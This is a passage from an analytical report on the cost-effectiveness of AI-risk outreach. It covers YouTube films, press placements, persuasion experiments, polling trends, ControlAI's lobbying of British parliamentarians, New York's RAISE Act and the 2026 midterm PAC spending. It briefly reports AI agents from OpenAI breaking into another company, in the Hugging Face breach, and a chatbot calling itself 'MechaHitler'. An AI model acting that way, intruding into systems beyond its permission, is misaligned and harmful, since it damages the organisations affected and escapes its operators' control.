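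Trazzi's main criticism was that viewing time is a poor guide to whether people act, which is what donors want. A video from a small channel, Siliconversations, urged viewers to email their representatives and led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. A collaboration between the campaign group ControlAI and the much larger Rational Animations led to fewer emails. Trazzi proposed replacing minutes with views multiplied by the share of viewers who do what the video asks.

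Abramovitch agreed that action was the aim, but he thought people often needed one to three years of contact with an idea before changing careers. Counting only immediate responses would give no credit to the videos they saw earlier. Sending an email takes much less effort than changing careers, so a count of actions would need quality weights too.

Trazzi also doubted that one ranking could cover videos with different purposes, such as introducing the topic, asking for a specific action or informing people who already work in the field. He would compare each video with others of its kind and give extra credit for original ideas, because people who follow AI safety on YouTube tend to subscribe to several of the channels. When five channels retell the same scenario, many of the views come from the same people, so the fifth video may be watched for as many minutes as the first but add much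 less.

### The AI in Context videos

80,000 Hours has published more detail about its videos than other creators. Its channel, AI in Context, released two long films in 2025. One dramatised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development gets out of control, and the other was about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". In December 2025 80,000 Hours reported these results:

| | *AI 2027* film | MechaHitler film |
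|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Reported cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The first film works out at 525 minutes per dollar and the second at about 144. Abramovitch and Chen's figure for the channel was about 340 a few months earlier, when the first film had fewer views and 80,000 Hours had estimated its cost at $126,000. A film keeps gaining views after the spending stops, so an estimate made soon after release tends to be too low.

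The costs leave out the mailing list that 80,000 Hours had spent years building, which a new creator wouldn't have. 80,000 Hours promoted the *AI 2027* film in a newsletter sent to the 500,000 people on that list. The newsletter can't account for most of the 8.9 million views, but it may have helped YouTube identify an audience in the first days.

80,000 Hours doesn't know how much an hour of viewing is worth. Its website readers are usually more attentive than people watching a video, and more of them belong to the audience it wants, but most viewers would not otherwise have found 80,000 Hours. It thinks an hour of viewing could reasonably be valued at anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour on the website. At those rates, the first film bought the equivalent of a website hour for between $0.33 and $33, and the second for between $1.17 and $117. 80,000 Hours says that even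 at the lowest valuation, the films compare well with other programmes it thinks worthwhile.

That exchange rate suits an organisation that wants to move people into useful careers. A donor who wants voters to care about AI might prefer the video audience, which is larger and less specialised. By the end of 2025, 80,000 Hours had not decided how to measure its videos' effects, and Messinger, who runs its video work, called this her team's biggest open question.

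### Press, books and sponsorship

Other media have fewer published figures, and most come from people who made or admired the work. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI risk in newspapers and magazines, estimated that it gets 254 minutes of reading per dollar. He assumed that readers spend 57 seconds on a short article and 123 seconds on a long one. He counted readers mostly from circulation figures, which he said might be too high. People skip most articles in a newspaper they buy, and if only one in ten of the people he counted read the article, the figure would be about 25 minutes per dollar.

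Press work can also aim at a few influential readers. Founders Pledge recently gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work. The centre had already placed stories in The Times, the Financial Times and the Guardian and on BBC Radio. Founders Pledge hopes the coverage will help protect Britain's AI safety policy, so total reading time would be a poor measure of whether the grant worked.

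*Writing Doom*, a 27-minute fictional film about superintelligence, had about 507,000 views. If viewers watched a third of it on average, they watched 4.6 million minutes in total. A reader divided this by the film's $20,000 prize to get 228 minutes per dollar. But the prize isn't the film's cost, which Trazzi expected to be higher than $20,000 once the director's time was included.

Sponsorship lets a donor reach an audience a creator already has. Spartz estimated that a sponsor might pay $30,000 to $70,000 for a place in a long video with a million views. If the sponsor's message lasted a minute and every viewer watched it, the sponsor would get 14 to 33 minutes of viewing per dollar. That is more than YouTube advertising provides for the same money, although some viewers will leave or skip the message. Paying an established creator to make a whole video about AI risk might do better still.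 A reader who had seen this done in France thought it could be more cost-effective than running a channel, but gave no figures.

The table puts the published estimates in the same unit, without quality weights.

| What the money pays for | Minutes per dollar | Hours from $100,000 at that rate | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* film | 525 | 875,000 | One very large hit |
| Newspaper and magazine articles | 254 | 423,000 | Circulation, not actual readers |
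| *Writing Doom* | 228 | 380,000 | Uses the prize as the cost |
| MechaHitler film | 144 | 240,000 | Followed a hit on the same channel |
| One-minute sponsor's message | 14–33 | 24,000–56,000 | Some viewers skip it |
| YouTube advertising | 8 | 14,000 | Excludes making the video |

Books are harder to compare because their costs are rarely public. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to warn a general audience about superintelligent AI. Messinger relayed a report that the book had about 5,000 orders before publication. Abramovitch estimates that a book takes about 1,000 minutes to read, so those copies would account for at most 5 million minutes, compared with 84 million for the *AI 2027* film. He would give books a higher weight because reading one takes more effort than watching a video.

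A book can also reach people through other media. AI in Context's third long film, released in 2026, adapts the book's story and draws on a five-hour interview with Soares. An estimate that credited the film's viewing time to both the book and the film would count it twice.

### A few hits account for much of the viewing

80,000 Hours expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for its first film. At 9.4 minutes per view, the average it later achieved, that would have been 1 to 3 minutes of viewing per dollar, less than advertising buys. The film got at least 178 times as many views as its makers expected, and it accounts for 77% of the views of the channel's first two films. On the Future of Life Institute's channel, three videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war account for about 12 million of 17 million views.

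YouTube contributes to this pattern by showing a video to more people when early viewers respond well, so a somewhat better video can get many times the audience. 80,000 Hours credits the film's storytelling, presenter and cinematic look, but also its topic. A BBC video about the same scenario also did unusually well, and another YouTuber's video on it got about eight times her average. A donor can pay for good lighting and an experienced editor, but can't count on finding another topic that draws so many viewers.

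An invented example shows what this means for the next dollar. Suppose a film costs $100,000, each view lasts 8 minutes, and the film gets either 50,000 views or 5 million. An ordinary result buys 4 minutes per dollar and a hit buys 400. If one film in 20 is a hit:

expected minutes per dollar = (0.95 × 4) + (0.05 × 400) = 23.8

The expected return is about three times that of YouTube advertising, but the donor has a 95% chance of doing worse than advertising. If one film in five were a hit, the expected return would be about 83. A hit rate of only about 1% would match advertising. So the case for funding video depends mostly on how often hits happen, which a list of well-known channels can't show.

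Abramovitch and Chen's list leaves out people who started a channel, spent money and gave up, as a reader pointed out. Mox nevertheless used the existing channels' average, about 120 minutes per dollar, to promote a three-month paid fellowship for 20 new creators. Some fellows might do better than that, but most new creators have no audience and are still learning to write and edit. A fairer forecast would include the failures and give less weight to a channel's record when it is based on one video. Messinger expected her team's views to fall back towards the average after its first success.

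Young channels may still deserve more funding than their early scores suggest. Doom Debates came last in all three of Dickens's rankings, but he thought they undervalued it because most of its expected value came from the chance that it would become much bigger. Its host argued that comparing one channel's first year with another's tenth would cause donors to miss good early investments. Abramovitch refused to count future growth because every creator could claim that theirs would be fast. He preferred to make small grants and expand the ones that worked.

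Expanding a successful channel can be slow. 80,000 Hours spent 9 to 11 weeks on each of its first two films, and scriptwriting caused the most delay. By the time of the third film, it had hired more staff and planned to have three people writing in parallel, but that film took longer than the earlier ones. Extra donations to the channel may therefore fund more writers long before they increase viewing.

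Promotion has a more predictable return, because the donor can choose a video that people already like and buy more views at a known price. 80,000 Hours found that an extra hour of attention cost about 100 times less from promoting videos than from promoting articles. Chen thought perhaps more creators should buy advertisements, although he accepted that viewers gained this way would be less interested on average.

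Once a video becomes a hit, its creator may no longer need donors. At the sponsorship prices Spartz gave, a film with 8.9 million views could earn $267,000 to $623,000, more than the $160,000 the *AI 2027* film cost. A film with 50,000 views would earn $1,500 to $3,500. Donations are therefore most likely to make a difference before anyone knows which videos will succeed, but most donations made at that stage will buy little attention.

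## Does that attention change what people believe or do?

Messages about AI risk change people's answers in surveys, but the studies that found the largest changes had no control group. Experiments on other political topics suggest that about half the change fades within weeks. Judging by those experiments, changing one person's mind for five weeks could cost anywhere from nine cents to several hundred dollars. More Americans see AI as an extinction risk now than in 2022, but nobody can tell how much campaigns contributed to the rise. A successful film could also repay its cost by recruiting a handful of researchers, though the evidence that films do this comes mostly from people's own accounts.

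### Experiments with messages about AI risk

The best evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not style.

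People who read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. On a 1-to-10 scale, also used in the third experiment, the difference was 0.31 points, which could be chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does, as critics of outreach often claim. They report no later survey of the same people, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

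A longer event may do more. Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after an hour-long event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Soares gave a short talk, Kestin raised objections, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before. It fell by 4 points among ten self-described experts, but only two of them changed their answers.

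The study had no control group, and about half of the audience didn't complete both surveys. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may also feel some pressure to agree with him. The audience wasn't typical, since its average estimate was already about 50% before the talk. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, half put the chance at 5% or less, although that question didn't ask them to assume that companies would go largely unimpeded.

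The Existential Risk Observatory has claimed much larger effects. In *Paper summary*, it showed media items to 500 Americans and Dutch people, in ten surveys of 50. One of its measures counted any increase in a person's estimate of the extinction risk, so a move from 5% to 6% counted as much as one from 5% to 50%. The observatory's founder says that, on average, 22% of people changed their minds lastingly about whether AI is an existential risk. In a follow-up, *AI X-risk in the news*, an item from The Economist raised median concern by more than 2.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. But participants answered the same questions just before and just after the item, and could easily guess what the researchers were looking for.

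Asking people whether they have changed gives even weaker evidence. In a pilot by Wilson, 79% of participants said that about three minutes of material had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 80% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. These are participants' own judgments of how their views changed. A before-and-after survey would at least have shown whether their answers changed.

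### Messages people like and messages that persuade

Some campaigners think outreach should say less about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes, including jobs, children and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs came first, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is because people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience of an AI takeover.

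The test shows which messages people prefer, but a message can be popular without changing anyone's mind. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that people's ratings of a message's persuasiveness rarely predict how much it persuades. A better test would show a jobs message to one random group and an extinction message to another, then compare their support for the same policy a month later.

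Even if jobs messages did best in that test, they might not get people to act. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw this as a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. People alarmed about jobs also might not support the rules that a donor worried about extinction wants.

One message may be able to use both themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which participants registered their reactions to messages as they heard them. The most effective story started with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach, and ended with future catastrophe. It worked with conservatives and liberals of both sexes. But this evidence, too, covers only how people react to a story,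 so it doesn't show what they believe a month later.

Campaigns can run experiments to find out which messages persuade before they buy advertising. Hewitt et al. (2024) found small but meaningful differences in how persuasive political advertisements were, and common theories were of limited use in predicting which would work. Testing mostly benefits campaigns that can afford to show the winning advertisement widely. A donor with $100,000 might therefore do more by testing messages for a larger campaign that would use the results than by buying advertisements.

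*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two large experiments in which people were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw it on video than if they read about it, but video was not much more persuasive than text. If this is also true of AI risk, a film's main advantage is that people watch it for longer than they would read an article.

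### Agreeing about a risk and acting on it

Many people agree that AI is dangerous but don't give the danger much weight. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People who disagreed often said that other problems were more urgent, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

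Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, although about 60% of people in various polls say they worry about losing control of AI. People can easily tell a pollster they worry about AI without weighing it against other problems, as they must in a ranking.

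The difference matters to politicians. Suppose a campaign raises the share of voters who want AI regulation from 60% to 65%, but none of them would change their vote over it. A legislator could ignore them without losing votes. If support stays at 60% but the share who would change their vote rises from 1% to 3%, the legislator has a reason to act in a close race. Most of the experiments above measured opinions about AI, so they are a poor guide to salience.

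Changing people's opinions also does not reliably lead them to act. In two experiments with nearly 18,000 people in total, researchers used AI to persuade people to support petitions. An approach's effect on support for a petition did not predict its effect on the number of people who signed. Even when a request is small, most people may not act on it. When Chen, Kalla and colleagues advertised a conversation with a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to take part, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 made at least two statements to the chatbot. The Siliconversations video had a higher response rate, with about one email to a representative for every 40 views, but its viewers had chosen to watch a video about AI.

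### What political campaigns have found

Campaigns have tested persuasion far more often than AI safety groups have. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom Americans vote for in general elections is zero. They had less evidence on television and online advertising than on mail, phone calls and canvassing. Contact many months before an election often had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded before election day.

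Kalla and Broockman think this is because voters can already rely on party labels and have heard both sides' arguments. Campaigns do persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where people can't use party labels to decide how to vote. AI risk currently resembles a ballot measure more than a general election, since the Engagious story worked with both conservatives and liberals. This favours early outreach, because persuasion will probably get harder if the parties take opposite sides. But Kalla and Broockman expect that early persuasion may fade in ballot measures too.

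There is also little sign that the right advertisement would have a large effect. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential election in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. The average effects were small regardless of the message, sender or recipient.

Campaigns can win more votes by using early experiments to find voters who can be persuaded. When the canvassing organisation Working America did this in one state, it gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than it would have by targeting based on polls, experience and intuition (Kalla and Broockman, 2017, *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading*).

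Chen, Kalla and colleagues measured how fast persuasion fades by showing participants a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately, but only about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. On an average of three questions, the effect fell from 0.349 to 0.196 points on a five-point scale, so 56% remained. If the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines faded at similar rates, 0.10 to 0.16 points would be left after five weeks.

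Campaigns may therefore have to keep spending to maintain a change in opinion. A person who starts following AI news after seeing a video may stay concerned without further campaign spending, but an average effect doesn't show how many people respond this way.

### The cost of a lasting change of mind

These results allow a rough estimate of cost:

cost per lasting change of mind = cost per view ÷ (effect after five weeks × share of the effect that remains outside the experiment)

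The last factor is needed because participants in an experiment have to watch the video and know they should pay attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how large the effect of unskippable YouTube ads would be. The median answer was 14% of the effect in the experiment, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

Campaign professionals estimated that such advertising cost $50 per 1,000 views during the 2024 election, or $0.05 per view. With the median answer of 14%, a lasting change of mind costs $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.14) = $7.14. Chen, Kalla and colleagues used the most pessimistic answer, 1%, which raises the cost to $100.

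The table repeats the calculation for other prices. The first row uses $2.70 per 1,000 views, the low end of the $2.70 to $8.10 range in Google's data. The third row extends the YouTube price of $0.03 for 15 seconds to three minutes, the length of the video that produced the five-point effect. The film's cost per view is its total cost divided by its 8.9 million views.

| What the donor pays for | Cost per view | 60% of the effect remains | 14% remains | 1% remains |
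|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement at Google's lowest price | $0.0027 | $0.09 | $0.39 | $5.40 |
| Advertisement at the 2024 election price | $0.05 | $1.67 | $7.14 | $100 |
| Three minutes of promoted video | $0.36 | $12 | $51 | $720 |
| *AI 2027* film | $0.018 | $0.60 | $2.57 | $36 |

For $100,000, a donor could change more than a million minds or fewer than 140. Most of the assumptions behind the table favor outreach. Chen, Kalla and colleagues chose the teacher's video because it had persuaded unusually many people in earlier research, so a typical message about AI may do worse. Five weeks is also short compared with the time it takes to pass a law. The discount may be too large for the film's viewers, who chose to watch, but many of them probably already agreed with the film.

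The observatory's 22% implies a far lower cost. If 22% of readers changed their minds, then by its founder's estimate of 254 minutes of reading per dollar, each change would cost 2 to 4 cents, and $100,000 would change several million minds. Part of the gap arises because listing AI as an extinction risk isn't the same as supporting a policy. But most of it probably comes from the missing control group and the use of circulation figures to count readers.

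Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that a chatbot persuaded people about as well as the teacher did, at an estimated $48 to $74 per person persuaded. That estimate assumes the effect is as large outside the experiment, so it isn't directly comparable with their $100 for advertising. An outreach group, AIGSI × AISGF, advertises chatbot conversations about AI risk and reports paying as little as $0.10 per click. It says users moved on average nearly halfway towards "Completely changed my mind" on its scale, but that average covers only those who chose to answer. A click also costs much less than a conversation, which cost Chen, Kalla and colleagues $3.68 when they advertised without offering payment.

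### How public opinion has changed

According to a review of earlier surveys in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Americans consistently report more concern than excitement about AI, although many say they feel both equally when a survey offers that choice.

Since 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans, without mentioning AI, to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Otto reports in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that 7% listed AI in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey.

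With 300 people in each survey, the latest figure has a margin of error of about five points. The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the rise from 15% to 24% probably isn't. The participants take paid surveys online and may know more about AI than other Americans. Otto calls the method rough and thinks majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction risk is still unlikely.

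Other polls show less movement. Trippenbach and colleagues found that concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60% up to 2025, and that polls on other harms were mixed. Both results can be true, because people may say they are worried about losing control of AI when asked, even if they have never thought about it, but will only list AI in answer to an open question if it comes to mind. The observatory's question may therefore capture a change that other polls miss, but it doesn't show whether AI affects how people vote.

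Comparing different polls can also suggest a trend that doesn't exist. The Center for AI Safety's statement got 59% support from Rethink Priorities' sample, 70% from American voters in a July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, and about 40% from Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The question was nearly the same each time, so much of the difference probably comes from whom the pollsters asked and when.

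### Did campaigns cause the change?

A national poll can't separate the effects of a campaign from the effects of other changes in the same years. While campaigners released films, books and open letters, many people also started using chatbots, heard predictions about job losses, or read about teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to an AI. In 2026 they could also read that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company.

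Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the Center for AI Safety's statement, an open letter calling for a pause and an international summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until stories about AI and suicide appeared in August 2025. This suggests that news of real harm gets more attention than warnings do, but the earlier warnings may have made people readier to see those stories as a reason for regulation.

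A campaign's reach also limits how much of the rise it can explain. There are about 260 million American adults, so a nine-point rise is about 23 million people. The *AI 2027* film had 8.9 million views worldwide. Even if every view came from a different American adult and the film changed all their minds, it would explain less than half of the rise. If it changed the minds of 22% of them, it would explain less than one point. Viewers may have told other people, but it's hard to see how one film could account for most of the change.

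Some effects can't be credited to the breach or the campaigning alone. Engagious's most effective story uses the Hugging Face breach as an example, so it would probably have been weaker without the breach. The breach may also have worried more people because campaigners explained what it meant. Researchers could measure how much the example adds by showing some people the story with the breach and others the story without it, but this wouldn't measure how many people would have heard of the breach anyway.

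A regional trial could separate a campaign's effect from other influences. Campaigners would pair similar regions, randomly choose one of each pair to get the advertisements, and survey people in both regions before the campaign and several weeks after. News and new products would reach both regions, so with enough pairs, any difference in how their answers changed would probably be due to the campaign. This wouldn't work for a popular YouTube video, because people in every region can watch it.

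The main difficulty is that detecting small effects requires very large surveys. If an experiment finds an effect of five percentage points and only 14% of it remains, the lasting effect is 0.7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, researchers would need about 80,000 people in each group, even if everyone in the chosen regions saw the advertisements. Most AI safety campaigns couldn't afford a survey that large. They could instead measure something cheaper to track, such as online searches or emails to representatives, or concentrate the advertising to produce a larger effect.

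The observatory's claim of 22% would be much easier to check, because detecting an effect that large takes only about 80 people in each group. Half would read an article about AI risk, half something unrelated, and all would answer the same question a month later. Chen, Kalla and colleagues paid about $2.39 for each chatbot conversation on a survey platform. At that price, two rounds with 160 people would cost less than $800.

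### Outreach as recruitment

A campaign that persuades few voters could still be worth its cost if it brought good researchers into the field. Extinction may also be a better topic for recruiting researchers than for reaching the general public. Trippenbach and colleagues advise against using it in mass campaigns, but they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community, including themselves, to act.

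80,000 Hours reports that its *AI 2027* film gained about 197,000 subscribers at $0.81 each, and its MechaHitler film gained about 50,000 at $3.48 each. The organization has no good data on who watches its videos.

Arb Research estimates that AI Safety Camp costs $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher it produces. At that rate, the first film's $160,000 would have produced 5 to 13 researchers. To match that, the film would only have to recruit one out of every 15,000 to 37,000 new subscribers. This seems possible, but recruits usually need training too, which costs more.

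Recruits also compete for places with people who would have applied anyway. MATS already gets about 18 applicants for every offer it makes, so a recruit who wins a place may replace someone else. If the recruit does 10% more good than the person they replace, the field gains the equivalent of a tenth of a researcher, and the film would need to recruit 50 to 130 people instead of 5 to 13. Outreach adds more if it finds people the field is short of, such as experienced managers or founders.

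The evidence that videos lead people into AI safety is mostly self-reported. Three people told Abramovitch that they worked in the field because of Robert Miles. They may have been right, but they can't know what they would have done without him. A researcher might have watched Miles, then read a book, taken a course and joined MATS. If asked about each separately, the researcher may say that all four were crucial, and adding up the answers would count one person four times. Surveys of researchers also leave out viewers who lost interest or decided that the problem was hopeless.

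80,000 Hours could get better evidence by sending its next film to a random half of its newsletter subscribers, then comparing how many people in each half apply for career advice or fellowships over the next two years. Some people in the other half would find the film by themselves, so the comparison would underestimate its effect. But it would be more reliable than asking researchers what had influenced them.

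Outreach could also recruit donors. One viewer who gave $160,000 to safety research instead of spending it on themselves would repay the cost of the *AI 2027* film. But many potential donors with new money work at AI companies and probably already know the arguments, so a film for the general public is an indirect way to reach them.

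## Does public concern change laws and companies, and can campaigns backfire?

Legislators follow public opinion more closely when voters care about an issue, and many American voters cared about AI in November 2026. But much of their anger was about data centres and that summer's AI incidents, so campaigners deserve only part of the credit. In the best-documented campaign, about three ControlAI staff persuaded 125 British parliamentarians to sign a statement on extinction risk, though the government has rejected the ban that ControlAI wants. Campaigns can also do harm, most plausibly by tying AI safety to one American party.

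### When policy follows opinion

Political scientists disagree about how much ordinary voters influence policy. *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (Burstein, 2003) reviewed 30 studies and concluded that opinion usually has some effect, and a larger one on salient issues. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002, and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect after accounting for those of rich people and organised interest groups. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most issues, so there are few cases where it is possible to tell whose preferences mattered.

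In the same data, when about 80% of Americans wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Going by that record, a law would have somewhat less than an even chance, and a campaign that raised support to 85% might not improve those odds much.

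Drawing voters' attention to an issue may do more. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) argues that companies usually get their way on technical questions that voters ignore, because politicians rely on their expertise and nobody else is watching. Companies lose much of this advantage once voters pay attention. AI regulation was a quiet issue in most places until 2025, but no longer was by late 2026.

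### What protests achieve

Protests are easier to study than most public pressure because the weather changes turnout by chance. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) studied the Tea Party rallies that American conservatives held on April 15, 2009. Rain kept people away from some rallies, so the researchers compared rainy and dry counties where rain had been equally likely that day. Dry counties had bigger rallies and, in 2010, more Republican votes, with each extra protester leading to well over one extra vote. Their representatives also voted more conservatively in Congress.

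Protests can also help their opponents. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Wasow found that Democrats gained 1.6 to 2.5% in presidential elections in counties near non-violent civil rights protests. Using rainfall in April 1968, he estimated that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%.

The results of rainfall studies look more certain than they are, because rain falls on whole regions at once and neighbouring counties are not really separate tests. Social Change Lab, a non-profit that studies protest movements, drew on a wider range of evidence in a 2022 review and put the effect of protests on voting at roughly one to six percentage points. Michael Dickens, in *Do Protests Work?* (2025), gave most weight to natural experiments and concluded that large, peaceful protests probably win votes.

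These findings may not carry over to AI. Hundreds of thousands of people attended the Tea Party rallies, and the movement could work through an existing party. AI protests have usually been far smaller and have had no party behind them. The studies measure the effect of higher turnout at a large movement's protests, while a donor to an AI protest group is funding a test of whether a large movement can form at all.

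### ControlAI's record in Britain

ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024 with no contacts. By May 5, 2026, it had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures for a statement that calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and describes superintelligence as a national security threat. Of these signatures, 93 came from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, reports these figures and declares a potential conflict of interest, because its authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI and was partly founded by ControlAI staff.

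Very little of this support came from the general public. ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. The British subscribers sent politicians over 10,000 emails, which led to an estimated five to ten signatures (4 to 8% of the total), or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. At that rate, the 2,000 emails prompted by the Siliconversations video would have led to one or two signatures.

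ControlAI's budget for this work is not public, but its staffing allows a rough estimate:

cost per signature = staff-years × cost of a staff-year ÷ signatures

Three advisers working for 16 months make four staff-years. Assuming each staff-year cost $150,000, each signature cost $4,800. If we count all 9 to 15 people ControlAI employed, the cost rises to between $14,400 and $24,000, although many of them were doing other work. At these rates, a gift of $100,000 would lead to 4 to 21 more signatures, or fewer if the most sympathetic politicians have already signed.

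lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and places it at or near the top for speed. That depends on whom you count. ControlAI gained about 94 parliamentarians a year, compared with 45 for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill. But only about half of ControlAI's Westminster signatories sit in the House of Commons, which works out at about 35 MPs a year. Zero Hour's 192 MPs in five and a half years come to the same rate. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. In ControlAI's favour, those two campaigns began with issues that voters and politicians already knew well, and the People's Pledge had a rich chairman and 61% support in the polls.

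Signatures can also disappear. The Conservative Environment Network once had more than 130 MPs, but only 49 remained after the 2024 election.

The signatories' later actions matter more. They spoke in two House of Lords debates, and in March 2026 some of them tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment. Eleven MPs supported it but the government did not, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70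 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

Bills like Sobel's rarely become law without the government's support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said this one was unlikely to make much progress after its second reading, due on November 13, and reported that the government had also rejected the emergency shutdown power.

In October, however, the government added its own clause to the cybersecurity bill. The clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). ControlAI's supporters had proposed emergency powers in the same bill seven months earlier, so the campaign may have helped. But the government acted only after the summer's incidents, and it already had an institute for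 testing advanced models, so officials may have wanted these powers anyway. ControlAI can reasonably claim credit for the amendment and Sobel's bill, but how much it contributed to the government's clause is unknown.

ControlAI mostly talks to people who don't run the government. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered others by almost nine to one. Companies may therefore have more influence than the number of signatures suggests.

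ControlAI has had similar success with legislators in Canada. Its only staff member there has briefed over 135 lawmakers since July 2025, and more than 40 now publicly support its Canadian statement, according to *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026). Parliamentary committees also held hearings on superintelligence, which *ControlAI’s 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) credits to the group's work. No independent evaluator has checked these claims, but public statements and hearings are easier to verify than changes of mind.

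### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The legislature passed it in June 2025, more than a year before the Hugging Face breach and two months before Americans began searching for "AI regulation" in noticeable numbers, so neither an incident nor strong public demand can explain why it passed. Assembly member Alex Bores and a colleague in the State Senate promoted the bill with support from advocacy groups, while few voters were following it. Books and videos may have drawn some of these people to the issue years earlier, but the direct work on the bill was policy advocacy.

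The lack of public attention also had a downside. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the bill in December 2025 only after the legislature's leaders agreed to weaken it. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. This fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics. Advocates could get a bill passed without much public attention, but few voters noticed when companies got it changed. More outreach in New York might have done the most good in the six months before Hochul signed the bill.

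The companies' allies then tried to make an example of Bores by opposing him when he ran for Congress.

### The midterm elections of November 2026

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules that would override state laws, while Public First wanted stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic donated to Public First's associated non-profit on the condition that none of the money went to elections. The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

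| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
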